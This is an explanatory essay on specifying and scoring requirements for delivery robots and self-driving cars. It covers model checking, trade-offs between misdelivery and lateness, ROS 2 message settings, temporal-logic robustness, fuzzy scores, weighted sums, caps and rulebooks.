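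In *Probabilistic Model Checking*, a survey of the technique's uses, Kwiatkowska, Norman and Parker (2025) report a clear shift in recent years from verifying finished designs towards synthesis, especially in robotics. The tools can handle very large models, such as those with more than ten billion states used to analyse the Bluetooth protocol. But the result is only as accurate as the probabilities in the model. If the addressee came with probability 0.25 instead of 0.4, perhaps because it was night, the best plan would reach only 0.8875 and miss the requirement. Newer kinds of model represent uncertainty about the probabilities, which helps when those probabilities come from limited data.

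Morse and colleagues applied the method to a simulated home-care robot that had to reach a person wandering at random around a grid. They varied the time limit, the top speed and the battery level at which the robot must recharge, which gave 540 combinations. For each one, PRISM took under a minute to compute the highest achievable probability of reaching the person. Loosening a limit never lowered that probability. Many combinations could not be ranked by strictness, because one allowed more time and another more speed, so the result was a set of the strictest combinations that still reached a probability of 0.9. These probabilities assume the best possible controller, so a real robot could do worse.

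### Two ways to deliver 1,000 parcels

The following invented figures compare two policies for the robot in the large building. Under policy A, the robot leaves each parcel at the addressee's room, while under policy B it checks the recipient's identity before handing over a parcel.

| Outcome per 1,000 parcels | Policy A: leave at the room | Policy B: check identity |
|---|---|---|
| Right person, on time | 950 | 880 |
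| Right person, late | 25 | 80 |
| Wrong person | 20 | 1 |
| Undelivered | 5 | 39 |

Policy A delivers more parcels to the right person on time and leaves fewer undelivered, but policy B sends far fewer to the wrong person, so neither policy dominates the other.

Suppose the owner requires 90 per cent of parcels to reach the right person on time. Policy B fails because it achieves only 88 per cent. If the owner instead caps wrong deliveries at 0.5 per cent, policy A fails because its rate is 2 per cent. An owner who sets both limits has to reject both policies.

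Choosing between the policies at random for each parcel doesn't help either, because the robot would have to use policy A for at least 28.6 per cent of parcels to meet the on-time demand, but for at most 21.1 per cent to stay within the cap. A faster identity check could help. Policy B delivers 80 parcels late and is 20 short of the on-time demand, so it would meet both limits if a quarter of the late parcels arrived on time. In that case, the slow fingerprint reader would have caused the apparent conflict.

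Without a better design, the owner can put a price on each failure. Let a late parcel cost 1, an undelivered one 5 and a wrong delivery $w$. Then 1,000 parcels cost

$$A: 25 + 5 \times 5 + 20w = 50 + 20w, \qquad B: 80 + 39 \times 5 + w = 275 + w.$$

Policy B is better when $19w$ exceeds 225, which means $w$ is above about 12. An owner who can't say exactly how bad a wrong delivery is may still be confident that it is much worse or much less serious than twelve late ones, which is enough to choose between the policies.

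### Medicine, post and food

For most medicines, a wrong delivery costs far more than 12. At $w = 100$, policy A costs 2,050 and policy B 375. Urgency complicates this, because it raises the other prices too. If a late parcel costs $l$ and an undelivered one $u$, policy B is cheaper when

$$19w > 55l + 34u.$$

For a drug that a patient needs within minutes, the penalties for lateness and non-delivery might each be ten times as large as before. The break-even value of $w$ then also rises tenfold, to about 118, so $w = 100$ is no longer enough to justify the check.

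The review *Use of Robots in Critical Care* reports that Aethon's TUG, a hospital robot, carried most medicines but not controlled drugs or those for immediate use. Late delivery or delivery to the wrong person is plausibly most harmful for these excluded medicines. Keeping them off the robot avoids the hardest choices, but a person still has to deliver them.

The penalty for misdelivering post depends on the item. A leaflet left at the wrong desk does little harm, and at $w = 2$ policy A has a total penalty of 90, compared with 277 for policy B. A bank card or a letter with a test result is closer to medicine, and a diagnosis read by the wrong person cannot be made private again. A kitchen can usually replace a wrong meal, but a hot meal loses value quickly. If the penalty is 3 for a late meal and 6 for a wrong one, the total is 220 for policy A and 441 for policy B. A meal for a patient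 with a severe allergy needs a much higher $w$.

Some deliveries have no named recipient. A drone that brings a defibrillator to someone in cardiac arrest should give it to whoever is there, so an identity check would only waste time.

The owner could therefore use policy A for ordinary post and policy B for medicine. If 700 of the 1,000 parcels were post and 300 were medicine, and each policy's error rates were the same for both kinds of parcel, 929 would reach the right person on time and about 14 would go to the wrong one. Almost all of the 14 would be post. A single cap of 0.5 per cent across all parcels would rule this out, so the specification needs a separate cap for each kind of parcel, and the robot must be able to identify which kind it is carrying.

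### Checking identity and turning back

Manufacturers and hospitals have built several kinds of identity check. Aethon's product page *ZenaRx Pharmacy Delivery Robot* advertises a cabinet that opens with a PIN and a fingerprint. The USPS Office of Inspector General's *Autonomous Mobile Robots and the Postal Service* (2018) describes pavement robots whose lids customers unlock with a phone app. *Assistive robotic systems in nursing care* reviews a system in which a nurse accompanies the robot, checks the medicine and confirms the handover on a tablet.

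Other robots only check that somebody is present. In *Nurses' Evaluation of a Service Robot for Inpatient Care*, the person playing the patient confirmed by voice or touchscreen and took the items. Anyone in the room could give such a confirmation, so it doesn't identify the recipient by itself.

A check can fail by accepting the wrong person or by refusing the right one. Refusals are one source of the late and undelivered parcels under policy B, so a stricter fingerprint threshold might reduce wrong deliveries but increase late and undelivered ones. The check also can't prevent mistakes made after the robot hands over the parcel. If a nurse opens the right compartment and gives the contents to the wrong patient, the robot's log will show a correct delivery.

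When nobody suitable answers, a robot with a locked compartment can take the parcel back. That outcome differs from both a late delivery and a wrong one: the parcel is safe and can go out again, but the addressee has nothing yet. It needs its own rule, or the robot can exploit it. A robot that never leaves its base satisfies every cap on wrong deliveries, much like the car that meets its safety rules by never moving. The rule should specify how long the robot waits, whom it alerts when it gives up, and who takes over. It could also set a second time limit, such as

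$$returned \rightarrow P_{\geq 0.95}[F^{\leq 15}\, right],$$

so that once a parcel comes back, somebody must get it to the addressee within fifteen minutes, 95 per cent of the time.

The better of the two policies can depend on what happens after a parcel is returned. If a porter takes over at once, the penalty for an undelivered parcel might be 2 instead of 5, and the break-even penalty for a wrong delivery falls from about 12 to 6.5. If returned parcels sit unnoticed overnight and the penalty for each is 20, the break-even penalty rises to about 39.

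Designers of a real return rule also have to weigh the machine's safety against the recipient's need. *Deployment, dispatch, and delivery*, a review of drones that carry defibrillators, lists the causes of failed deliveries, including an unstable connection that triggered an automatic return home. The rule protected the drone and people on the ground, but the defibrillator did not arrive.

### Late, stale and misdirected messages

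The same conflict occurs inside the robot, between its software components. Many robots run ROS 2, an open-source set of robot software in which components such as a camera driver, a route planner and a wheel controller exchange messages. A component publishes messages on a named topic, and every component that subscribes to the topic receives them. Middleware, the layer of software that carries the messages, has settings that developers can choose for each topic. Three of them correspond closely to the delivery problem:

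- Reliability determines whether the middleware resends lost messages ("reliable") or sends each one once and moves on ("best effort").
- The deadline is the longest acceptable gap between one message and the next. If a gap is longer, the middleware can notify the components.
- The lifespan is how long a message remains valid after its publication. The middleware discards older messages without delivering them.

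Resending lost messages can deliver stale data. Suppose a tracker publishes a pedestrian's position every 50 ms and the wireless link drops out for 400 ms, losing eight messages. With the reliable setting and a queue of ten, the middleware can deliver all eight when the link returns, oldest first. A pedestrian who walks at 1.5 m/s has moved 0.6 m since the oldest position, so a planner that acts on each message as it arrives will first steer around a place the person has left. With a lifespan of 100 ms, the middleware delivers only the newest positions. With best effort, the planner loses all eight messages, but the next one it receives is fresh.

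A lifespan prevents a message from being delivered once it is too old. This suits position updates, because a newer one will soon arrive, but not a stop command, which the robot should obey even if it arrives 400 ms late. ROS 2 sets no limit on lifespan by default, so old messages remain valid unless a developer sets one.

The deadline setting does not solve the problem because it applies to the gap between messages, not their age. If every position arrives two seconds old but exactly 50 ms after the previous one, the stream meets its deadline.

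None of the three settings ensures that a message reaches the right component. ROS 2 connects components by topic name and message type, provided that their settings are compatible. If two robots share a network and both wheel controllers subscribe to a topic with the same name, a command meant for one will move both. A test program that someone forgot to close may also keep publishing speed commands, which the wheel controller will execute alongside the planner's. The reliable setting makes this worse because the middleware then resends the misdirected commands too.

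Developers can give each robot its own topic names, separate the robots' networks, or restrict which components may publish commands. Like the identity check for parcels, these measures help prevent wrong deliveries but can also block correct ones. If an error in the permissions blocks the real planner, the robot needs a rule for what to do when no commands arrive, usually to stop.

*Scalable and heterogenous mobile robot fleet-based task automation in crowded hospital environments* describes a robot that used ROS 2 and carried blood samples from intensive care to the laboratory at Tartu University Hospital in Estonia. The team's advice includes giving every component the same middleware configuration and testing the building for places without network coverage. Engineers can also apply probabilistic model checking. Kwiatkowska and colleagues mention its use to analyse publish-subscribe messaging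 when networks delay or lose messages.

### What field studies count

Studies of deployed delivery robots rarely report how often a delivery went to the wrong recipient. They usually report the number of completed trips or the time or labour saved. *Cost effectiveness of an automated delivery robot program* (2026) reports that a robot program in an intensive care unit freed about 553 nursing hours per year, and gives the cost per hour saved. *Collaborative Robotics, Mobile Platforms, and Total Laboratory Automation in Clinical Diagnostics* repeats a report that the hospital robot Moxi had made more than 1.25 million deliveries by 2025, but readers can't judge reliability from that total without the number of failures. The same review warns that evidence on mobile robots in clinical laboratories is sparse and often comes from pilots or vendors.

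Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of smart and digital transformation on pharmacy intravenous admixture services*, studied a hospital in Qingdao, China, whose pharmacy prepares about 3,500 infusion bags a day. Its robots carry bags for up to four wards in separate compartments, and only designated staff from each ward can open that ward's compartment. If a robot strays from its route or a lift fails, people take over the delivery. Between the three months before the digital transformation and the three months after, the average time to deliver the same quantity fell from 103 to 70 minutes, and delivery errors fell by nearly four-fifths.

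It is unclear how common the errors were, because the figures in the paper's abstract and results table differ by a factor of ten. The abstract gives a fall from 0.033 to 0.0073 per cent, and the table gives a fall from 0.33 to 0.073 per cent. At 3,500 bags a day, the lower rate after the robots were introduced would mean one error every four days by the abstract's figure, or two to three a day by the table's. All four figures, including those from before the robots, are below the 0.5 per cent cap in the invented example, so a hospital like this one would need a stricter cap.

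The robots may not account for all of the improvement. The hospital introduced automatic labelling and better scanning at the same time, and the number of wards doubled. Xu and colleagues mention bags going to the wrong ward as a common error but do not report it separately from other delivery errors. The recipient in their study is a ward, so nurses still had to get each bag to the right patient.

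*On realizing autonomous transport services in multi story buildings* tested a robot with an arm that opens doors and uses lifts. With a supervisor alongside to rescue it, the robot completed 88.6 per cent of 79 tasks in a care home for older people and 80 per cent of 40 tasks in a university building. Successful trips took about six minutes on average, but the longest took 13 minutes 47 seconds, so at least one would have missed a ten-minute deadline. Both success rates are below 90 per cent even without a deadline, although 79 tasks are too few to show that the long-run rate in the care home is below 90 per cent.

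The 11 failures at doors and 6 in lifts add up to the 17 failed tasks, so no task was counted as failed because it reached the wrong recipient. Some tasks involved delivering a message, which the robot showed to whichever person it detected at the destination. A run could therefore count as a success even if the wrong person read the message.

Lee, Kim and colleagues, in *Feasibility of autonomous medication delivery robots considering elevator utilization*, analysed 122 non-urgent medicine deliveries in a large hospital in June 2025. When the lifts were busier, deliveries took longer and more of them failed, mostly because passengers or cargo blocked the robot. A requirement that sets a single probability of on-time delivery for the whole day would not account for this variation. Lee and colleagues recommend scheduling deliveries for times when the lifts are quieter, which works for routine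 medicines but not for urgent ones.

In 18 studies of drones carrying defibrillators, success rates ranged from 81 to 100 per cent, and 12 studies reported no failures. Many of the studies were small, including one with 9 successes in 11 flights.

Completion rates can also include deliveries that needed human help. *Is Robot Labor Labor?* (2026), based on fieldwork with street delivery robots, found that operators quietly followed the robots along their routes, while shop staff loaded them and confirmed deliveries in separate apps. The USPS Office of Inspector General reported in 2018 that street robots worked on their own 70 to 90 per cent of the time and handed control to a remote operator at crossings or in unfamiliar situations. A specification that requires 90 per cent success should therefore state how much human help is allowed.

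Small trials are poorly suited to measuring misdelivery. To show with 95 per cent confidence that fewer than 0.5 per cent of parcels go to the wrong person, a team would need about 600 deliveries in a row without a misdelivery. For 0.1 per cent, it would need about 3,000. Some studies do not measure misdelivery at all. *Modeling Trust Dynamics in Robot-Assisted Delivery* (2025), for example, defined a failure in its medicine-delivery experiment as an incomplete delivery.

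Wrong deliveries are also easy to overlook. In *Impact of Different Failures on a Robot's Perceived Reliability*, Violette, Wu and colleagues (2026) showed 326 people videos of a robot arm that was supposed to put a plastic bottle in the bin, and had them bet on its next attempt. People lost much more confidence when the arm fumbled or froze than when it smoothly threw away the wrong object, although the statistical evidence for a difference between failure types was weak. When the wrong object was a reusable thermos, 42 per cent of viewers thought the robot had succeeded. A robot that hands a parcel to the wrong person may also look successful to a bystander, so an owner who waits for complaints will probably undercount wrong deliveries. Recording who opened the compartment and comparing that with the name on the parcel is more dependable.

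## Measuring how badly a requirement is broken

A count of wrong deliveries treats them all as equally bad, and a pass-or-fail rule does the same for all violations. Such a rule gives no guidance when every option breaks it, as with the car that must either crash or leave the road. A car that must briefly exceed the speed limit to clear a level crossing would fail the rule at 50 km/h just as it would at 120 km/h.

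A violation score is zero when the robot meets a requirement and grows with how badly the robot breaks it. *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (Censi, Slutsky et al., 2019) builds specifications for self-driving cars from such scores. The specifications deliberately have no category for impossible situations, because a car has to do something even when all the outcomes are terrible, and it should then do the least terrible thing.

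### Scoring speed and collisions

Censi and colleagues illustrate the idea with a limit of 45 km/h. Their simplest rule gives a penalty of 0 if the car always stays below the limit and 1 otherwise. A better one counts the time the car spends above the limit. A third multiplies that time by the difference between the car's top speed and the limit. The last two can disagree, as these invented runs show:

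| Run | 0-or-1 penalty | Seconds above limit | Seconds × top excess (km/h) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds at 50 km/h | 1 | 10 | 50 |
| 4 seconds at 90 km/h | 1 | 4 | 180 |

If only time counts, the car gets the best score by speeding as fast as it can to shorten the violation. The product removes that incentive here, but it wrongly applies the top speed to the whole period. A car that drives at 46 km/h for a minute and at 55 for one second scores 61 × 10 = 610. A car that drives at 54 km/h for the full 61 seconds scores only 549, although it was much faster nearly all the time. Adding up the excess second by second gives 70 and 549, which ranks the two runs more sensibly. Censi and colleagues offer their formulas as simplified examples, so this is not a criticism of their cars, but it shows that a plausible score can easily rank runs in the wrong order.

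For collisions with people, the proposed measure is the kinetic energy transferred to human bodies. A car that minimises this energy avoids the collision if it can and otherwise slows down as much as possible. Kinetic energy grows with the square of speed, so late braking still helps a great deal. In the earlier braking example, the car with the slower detector braked from 20 m/s and hit the obstacle at 5.7 m/s, having lost about 92 per cent of its kinetic energy. A rule that only forbids collisions would not take that reduction into account.

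*ScenicRules* (Chang, Beyazit and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for testing driving software, uses a slightly different score for hitting a pedestrian or cyclist: the energy the car loses plus the energy the person gains. Neither score measures injury directly, because injury also depends on the person's age and where the car strikes them.

### Signal temporal logic

Engineers need a systematic way to turn a written rule into a score. Many use signal temporal logic, a notation for requirements on quantities that vary over time, such as speed or distance. Mehdipour, Althoff and colleagues (2023) found it to be the preferred logic for traffic rules in the research they surveyed in *Formal methods to comply with rules of the road in autonomous driving*. They write a speed limit as $G_{[0,T]}(v(t) < v_{max})$, where $G$ means "always" (or "globally") and $[0,T]$ is the period in which the rule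 applies. The operator $F$, which appeared in the robot vacuum cleaner's requirement, means "eventually".

Each formula has a robustness value as well as a true-or-false verdict. Engineers compute it from the inside out:

- For a comparison such as $d \geq 2$, the robustness at each moment is the margin, $d - 2$.
- For "always", it is the smallest value in the interval.
- For "eventually", it is the largest value in the interval.
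- For "A and B", it is the smaller of the two values, and for "A or B" the larger.
- For "not A", it is the value for A with its sign reversed.

A positive result means that the trajectory satisfies the formula, and a negative result means that it violates it. Zero is the borderline.

Suppose a robot must always keep at least 2 m away from a person, and its log contains one distance per second:

| Second | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
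|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance (m) | 5.0 | 3.1 | 2.4 | 1.6 | 2.2 | 4.0 |
| Margin (m) | 3.0 | 1.1 | 0.4 | −0.4 | 0.2 | 2.0 |

The smallest margin is −0.4 m, so the robustness of $G_{[0,5]}(d \geq 2)$ is −0.4 m. An engineer turns this into a violation score by reversing the sign and replacing any negative result with zero, which gives 0.4 m.

The operators can also be nested. The formula $G_{[0,4]}F_{[0,1]}(d \geq 2)$ requires that, at every moment up to second 4, the robot is at least 2 m away then or within the next second. The larger margins in each pair of neighbouring seconds are 3.0, 1.1, 0.4, 0.2 and 2.0. The smallest is 0.2, so the same run satisfies this weaker rule.

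Robustness in metres can be a poor measure of lateness. Suppose a delivery robot must come within 1 m of the addressee's desk in ten minutes. One robot gets stuck behind a locked door 3 m from the desk and never makes the delivery, so its robustness is −2 m. Another, travelling at 1 m/s, is 6 m from the desk at the deadline and arrives five seconds late. Its robustness is −5 m, so it scores worse than the robot that got stuck.

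Temporal robustness suits this requirement better because it would show that the second robot missed by five seconds. *Temporal logics and formal synthesis for robot planning and control* (2026) describes it as robustness against delays and advancements. In *Lexicographic Minimum-Violation Motion Planning using Signal Temporal Logic*, Halder, Kiltz and colleagues (2026) report that many planning methods optimise spatial robustness, but only a few optimise temporal robustness. They propose a measure that combines the two.

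### What the worst moment hides

Standard robustness for an "always" rule depends only on the worst moment. If the robot's distances had been 5.0, 1.6, 1.6, 1.6, 1.6 and 4.0 m, its robustness would still be −0.4, even though it would have been too close for four readings instead of one. When planning software maximises this value, improving any moment except the worst does not raise it. Similarly, when "and" joins several requirements, the worst one hides changes in the others. *Robust Multi-Agent Coordination from CaTL+ Specifications* (2022) calls this masking.

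One obvious remedy, averaging the margins over time, can give the wrong verdict. The run in the table broke the rule, yet its average margin is 1.05 m, which is a comfortable pass. Researchers call a robustness measure sound if its sign always matches the verdict, so a plain average is not sound. Averaging only the shortfalls avoids the problem. This gives 0.07 m for the run in the table and 0.27 m for the run with four close readings.

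*Arithmetic-Geometric Mean Robustness for Control from Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (2019) proposes a sound measure based on averages. In one example, three signals reach the same best margin, so standard robustness gives each of them 0.5. The averaged measure gives them 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125 because it takes into account every time a signal satisfies the condition. This makes sense if satisfying the condition for longer is better, but it makes less sense for a delivery, where the robot only has to reach the desk once and should gain nothing by staying there.

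The kind of average also matters. *Average-based Robustness for Continuous-Time Signal Temporal Logic* (2019) argues for using a geometric mean when a single near-violation should weigh heavily. Two margins of 1.0 m have the same arithmetic mean as margins of 1.9 m and 0.1 m, but the geometric mean is 1.0 m for the first pair and 0.44 m for the second.

A margin also leaves out what is about to happen. A car 2.5 m from a parked van has the same margin as a car 2.5 m from an approaching van, but the second car is more likely to break the rule soon. *Model Predictive Robustness of Signal Temporal Logic Predicates* (2022) therefore requires robustness to rise with the probability of satisfying the rule, which means predicting how the vehicles will move. The prediction helps a car choose its next manoeuvre, but it is less useful for judging a finished run, when the outcome is already known.

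### Leaving the drivable area

Chang and colleagues adjusted the standard measure for their rule about staying on the drivable area. They started with the area of the car that lies outside it, which works while the car is partly on the road. Once the whole car has left, that area stops growing, and a car just past the edge scores the same as one far out in a field. Chang and colleagues therefore add the square of the distance between the car and the drivable area:

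$$\text{score} = \max_t \left( \text{area outside} + \text{distance}^2 \right).$$

For a car 4.5 m long and 1.8 m wide, the score changes as follows:

| Position of the car | Area outside (m²) | Distance² (m²) | Score (m²) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half off the road | 4.05 | 0 | 4.05 |
| Just past the edge | 8.1 | 0 | 8.1 |
| 3 m past the edge | 8.1 | 9 | 17.1 |
| 10 m past the edge | 8.1 | 100 | 108.1 |

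Once a car has left the road, staying near it now gives a better score. The score still uses only the worst time step, so a car that returns at once scores the same as one that stays off the road at the same distance. It also ignores what is beside the road, so going 3 m off the road adds 9 whether the car is on grass or in deep water.

### Maximum or sum

For the rules about keeping clear of other vehicles, Chang and colleagues score the largest shortfall during the run, but they also tested the sum of all shortfalls. Suppose a car must keep 2 m away from other vehicles and has two possible trajectories, with one reading per second:

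| Trajectory | Shortfalls (m) | Maximum | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| One close pass | 0, 0, 1.0, 0, 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Slightly too close throughout | 0.3, 0.3, 0.3, 0.3, 0.3 | 0.3 | 1.5 |

The second trajectory scores better on the maximum, and the first on the sum. If a collision is the main worry, the maximum is probably the better choice, because being 0.3 m too close still leaves a gap of 1.7 m. The sum suits harm that builds up over time, such as a cyclist's discomfort when a car stays alongside.

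The sum also depends on how often the software takes a reading, so ten times as many readings give about ten times the score. Multiplying each shortfall by the time between readings corrects this. The corrected sum can still be lower for a faster, more dangerous pass. A car that passes a cyclist 0.5 m too close over a stretch of 10 m accumulates 1 metre-second at 5 m/s, but only 0.5 at 10 m/s. A clearance rule therefore needs to include speed, but Mehdipour and colleagues point out that there is no obvious formula for which combinations of distance and speed would look safe to a pedestrian.

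The choice between maximum and sum may seldom matter in practice. When Chang and colleagues compared their rules with people's preferences between trajectories, switching to the sum changed which trajectory ranked higher under the rules in only six comparisons, and lowered agreement with people from 80.97 to 80.92 per cent. Checking only whether the centre of the car, instead of the whole car, was on the correct side of the road had a larger effect, changing the ranking in 69 comparisons and lowering agreement to 78.95 per cent.

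### Scoring "slow" and "quickly"

Signal temporal logic needs a threshold, and many requirements don't include one. An owner may want a home-care robot to move "slowly" without having a particular speed in mind. Fuzzy logic handles such words with a membership function, a curve that gives each speed a value from 0 (not slow at all) to 1 (completely slow). Subtracting this value from 1 gives a violation score. A membership of 0.8 means that the speed fits the word fairly well, not that the robot is slow 80 per cent of the time or has an 80 per cent chance of being slow.

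Morse and colleagues used such curves to choose among the 540 combinations of limits for their simulated home-care robot. They drew two curves for "slow". On the steep curve, a top speed below 3 units is highly desirable and 5 units is very undesirable. The other is a straight line that falls steadily and is more tolerant of the speeds between. Three more curves express how quickly the robot should reach the person, and another expresses how low its battery may run before it recharges. A combination's overall score is the lowest of its three values. They then looked for the highest-scoring combination among those that gave the robot at least a 0.9 probability of reaching the person.

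| Curve for "slow" | Curve for "quickly" | Best score | Top speed and time limit of the best combinations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steep | Very fast | 0.0286 | 4 and 5 |
| Straight | Very fast | 0.1353 | 5 and 4 |
| Either | Fast | 0.5 | 4 and 5 |
| Either | Medium | 0.8176 | 4 and 5, 3 and 6, 4 and 6 |

A top speed of 4 with a time limit of 5 is among the best choices for five of the six pairs of curves. The same design scores anywhere from nearly 0 to more than 0.8, depending on the curves. The scores are therefore useful for comparing designs under one set of curves, but a score quoted without its curves means little. Morse and colleagues acknowledge that the curves express the designer's subjective judgement. An owner could reasonably ask to see them, because it is much easier to raise a score by drawing a gentler curve than by building a better robot.

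Taking the lowest value also causes masking. With the "medium" curve, both curves for "slow" lead to the same score, and all the best combinations have the same battery threshold. The battery curve probably set the score, in which case a slower robot would not have improved it.

RELAX, a requirements language for self-adaptive systems, also uses fuzzy logic to describe partial satisfaction. In *Formal Specification and Analysis of Autonomous Systems under Partial Compliance*, Morse, Araiza-Illan and colleagues (2016) contrast such languages with Chopra's proposal to keep requirements hard and let their tolerances depend on the environment. Under that approach, "slowly" might become a strict limit of 0.3 m/s near a person and 1 m/s in an empty room. These limits are easier to check than a curve, but someone still has to choose them, and like any strict limit, they give no guidance once the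 robot breaks them.

### Relaxing a specification in steps

Engineers can also explore compromises without giving "slow" a number between 0 and 1. Morse and colleagues (2016) listed progressively weaker specifications for a domestic robot that assists a person with memory loss. The person again wanders at random, on a grid of 7 by 7 cells. Each specification combines one of six top-speed limits with one of ten time limits for reaching the person, giving 60 in all. The strictest sets both limits to 1. Raising either limit relaxes the specification, because the robot may still do everything it could before, and more.

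These specifications form a lattice in which, as with the 540 combinations, only some pairs can be ranked by strictness. A limit of speed 2 and time 4 is stricter than one of speed 3 and time 5, but neither a limit of speed 2 and time 6 nor one of speed 4 and time 4 is stricter than the other.

As in the 2017 study, PRISM computed the probability of reaching the person in time with the best possible controller. Here each probability is for the worst starting position, so a single bad position can make a specification look unworkable even if the robot would rarely start there. The robot could not meet the strictest specification at any battery level tested. With an initial charge above 5 units, Morse and colleagues identified three acceptable compromises: speed 4 and time 4, speed 3 and time 5, or speed 2 and time 6. They preferred the last because a slower robot is safer. When the charge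 was about 4 units, they accepted only the two faster options, probably because the battery loses a unit in every cycle in which the robot moves, so a slow trip can drain it.

The lattice shows the designer how much each concession gains. Morse and colleagues describe looking for a "cliff edge", a speed limit above which success is almost certain, so raising it further adds little. They still had to choose between the three compromises themselves, which they did by putting safety ahead of speed of service. With the fuzzy curves of the 2017 study, such a choice can be automatic, but only because the designer has already expressed a preference in drawing them.

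### Metres, seconds and joules

A robot with several requirements has scores in several units, such as metres for clearance, seconds for lateness and joules for collision severity. In *Quantitative Monitoring of Signal First-Order Logic*, Chalupa, Henzinger and colleagues (2026) warn that robustness has no direct physical meaning when a formula combines different units, and note that signal temporal logic has the same limitation.

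The choice of unit can change which violation determines the robustness score. Suppose a car comes 0.4 m too close to a cyclist and exceeds the speed limit by 1 km/h. If one formula requires both sufficient clearance and legal speed, its robustness is the lower of −0.4 and −1, so speeding determines the score. If speed is measured in metres per second instead, the value for speeding is −0.28, so clearance determines the score.

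Chalupa and colleagues suggest dividing each quantity by a known operating bound, which removes the units. If the required clearance is 2 m and the speed limit is 45 km/h, dividing by these limits gives violations of 0.2 and 0.022. The clearance violation is now larger whether the engineer measures speed in kilometres per hour or metres per second. But the result still depends on the bound. If the engineer divides the clearance by the 50 m range of the car's sensor instead, its violation falls to 0.008 and the speed violation is larger again. Each bound therefore acts as a weight, even if the engineer chose it only to remove the units.

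Another method uses an S-shaped function to rescale every score into the same range. *Learning Model Checking and the Kernel Trick for Signal Temporal Logic* (2022) uses the hyperbolic tangent, which lies between −1 and 1. The signals in that paper usually stay between −3 and 3, so they almost never reach a threshold of 10 or 10 million. The raw robustness values for these two thresholds differ enormously, but the rescaled values are nearly equal. This helps when extreme values would otherwise have too much influence on a learning program. It is risky for violation scores, because speeding by 5 km/h and by 50 km/h would both score almost exactly 1, making the rescaled score little better than the 0-or-1 penalty.

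Scaling can stop a requirement from dominating merely because its unit produces large numbers, but it cannot determine how many seconds of lateness are as bad as losing half a metre of clearance. That depends on what the robot is carrying and whom it is passing. An engineer can avoid the question by comparing clearance only with clearance and lateness only with lateness, but then has to decide which matters more when no trajectory is best on both.

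## Weights, limits and priority orders

Violation scores show how badly each option breaks each requirement, but they don't determine which option a robot should take. Engineers can encode that choice by weighting the scores, by capping some of them, or by ranking the requirements. Suppose a delivery robot has three routes to a ward:

| Route | Too close to people (cm) | Late (minutes) |
|---|---|---|
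| Long way round | 0 | 10 |
| Side corridor | 6 | 6 |
| Main corridor | 10 | 0 |

No route dominates another, because any route that is better on clearance is worse on lateness. The three methods treat the side corridor very differently.

### Weighted sums

In a weighted sum, each violation is multiplied by a weight, and the robot picks the option with the lowest total. If each centimetre has weight $p$ and each minute has weight $q$, the totals are $10q$ for the long way round, $6p + 6q$ for the side corridor and $10p$ for the main corridor. The side corridor beats the long way round only if $6p < 4q$, so $p$ must be less than two-thirds of $q$. It beats the main corridor only if $6q < 4p$, so $q$ must be less than two-thirds of $p$. No positive weights satisfy both conditions, so the robot never takes the side corridor.

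Over many trips, a robot that alternated between the other two routes would average 5 cm and 5 minutes, which is better than the side corridor's 6 cm and 6 minutes. If the owner cares only about averages, it is therefore correct to use a weighted sum that excludes the side corridor. But on a single trip the robot has to choose one route, and an owner may prefer a moderate violation of both requirements to a large violation of either.

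An engineer who shares that preference can square the scores before adding them. With equal weights, the totals are then 100, 72 and 100, and the side corridor has the lowest. Squaring makes the tenth minute of lateness count much more than the first, which may or may not be appropriate for the parcel.

### Limits

An engineer can instead minimise one violation while capping the others. If the robot minimises lateness and may come at most 6 cm too close, it takes the side corridor. With a cap of 5 cm it goes the long way round, and with a cap of 10 cm it uses the main corridor. Capping can therefore lead to an option that no set of weights would produce. Owners may also find a cap easier to judge than a weight per centimetre. The drawback is that differences within the cap are ignored, so under a 6 cm cap, coming 6 cm too close counts the same as keeping the full distance.

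Caps can also rule out every option. If the owner allows at most 5 cm and 5 minutes, no route qualifies, and the planning software reports no solution. The delivery robot can then wait in the lobby and ask for help, but a car about to hit something cannot wait. Xiao, Mehdipour and colleagues (2021) note in *Rule-based Evaluation and Optimal Control for Autonomous Driving* that a common type of car controller can easily fail to find a solution for this reason, especially when engineers combine safety requirements with the physical limits of steering and braking.

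The software then needs a rule for raising the caps. Raising both by one unit would allow the side corridor, but that treats a centimetre and a minute as equivalent. Raising one cap before the other requires a priority order.

### Strict priority

Under strict priority, also called lexicographic priority, the robot compares options on the top requirement first and uses each lower requirement only to break ties on those above it. The robot takes the long way round if clearance ranks first, and the main corridor if punctuality does. It never takes the side corridor, because strict priority does not allow compromise between requirements.

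Strict priority always gives an answer, even when every option breaks the top requirement, and nobody has to decide how many minutes a centimetre is worth. But it requires a complete ranking, and engineers may have no view on how to rank some pairs of requirements.

### Rulebooks

The rulebooks of Censi and colleagues allow for such gaps. A rulebook is a finite set of rules, each with a violation score, together with a ranking. One rule may outrank another, two rules may have equal rank, or the ranking may leave them unranked. Trajectory $x$ is at least as good as trajectory $y$ if, for every rule on which $x$ does worse, $x$ does better on some higher-ranked rule. In symbols, $x \lesssim y$ means that

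$$\text{for every rule } r \text{ with } r(x) > r(y), \text{ some rule } r' > r \text{ has } r'(x) < r'(y).$$

If trajectory $x$ is at least as good as trajectory $y$ but not the other way round, $x$ is strictly better. If neither is at least as good as the other, the rulebook leaves them unranked. Two trajectories count as equally good only if they have the same score on every rule.

In one example, a car comes up behind an obstacle in its lane and can follow any of four trajectories. Trajectory $a$ stays behind the obstacle, $b$ squeezes past it within the lane, $c$ crosses the lane boundary to leave more room, and $d$ does the same by a longer path. Apart from path length, the scores are simplified to 0 or 1:

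| Trajectory | Blockage | Lane keeping | Clearance | Path length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $a$ | 1 | 0 | 1 | shortest |
| $b$ | 0 | 0 | 1 | second shortest |
| $c$ | 0 | 1 | 0 | second longest |
| $d$ | 0 | 1 | 0 | longest |

The blockage rule ranks highest and path length lowest. Lane keeping and clearance come in between, with no ranking between the two.

All the other trajectories beat $a$. They are longer, and $c$ and $d$ also cross the lane boundary, but they do better on blockage, which outranks both path length and lane keeping. Trajectory $c$ beats $d$ because it is shorter and they are otherwise equal. Trajectories $b$ and $c$ are unranked because $b$ does worse on clearance, $c$ does worse on lane keeping, and they tie on blockage, the only rule that outranks either of those two. Trajectories $b$ and $d$ are unranked for the same reason. Although $b$ is shorter than $d$, path length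 ranks too low to make up for its worse clearance.

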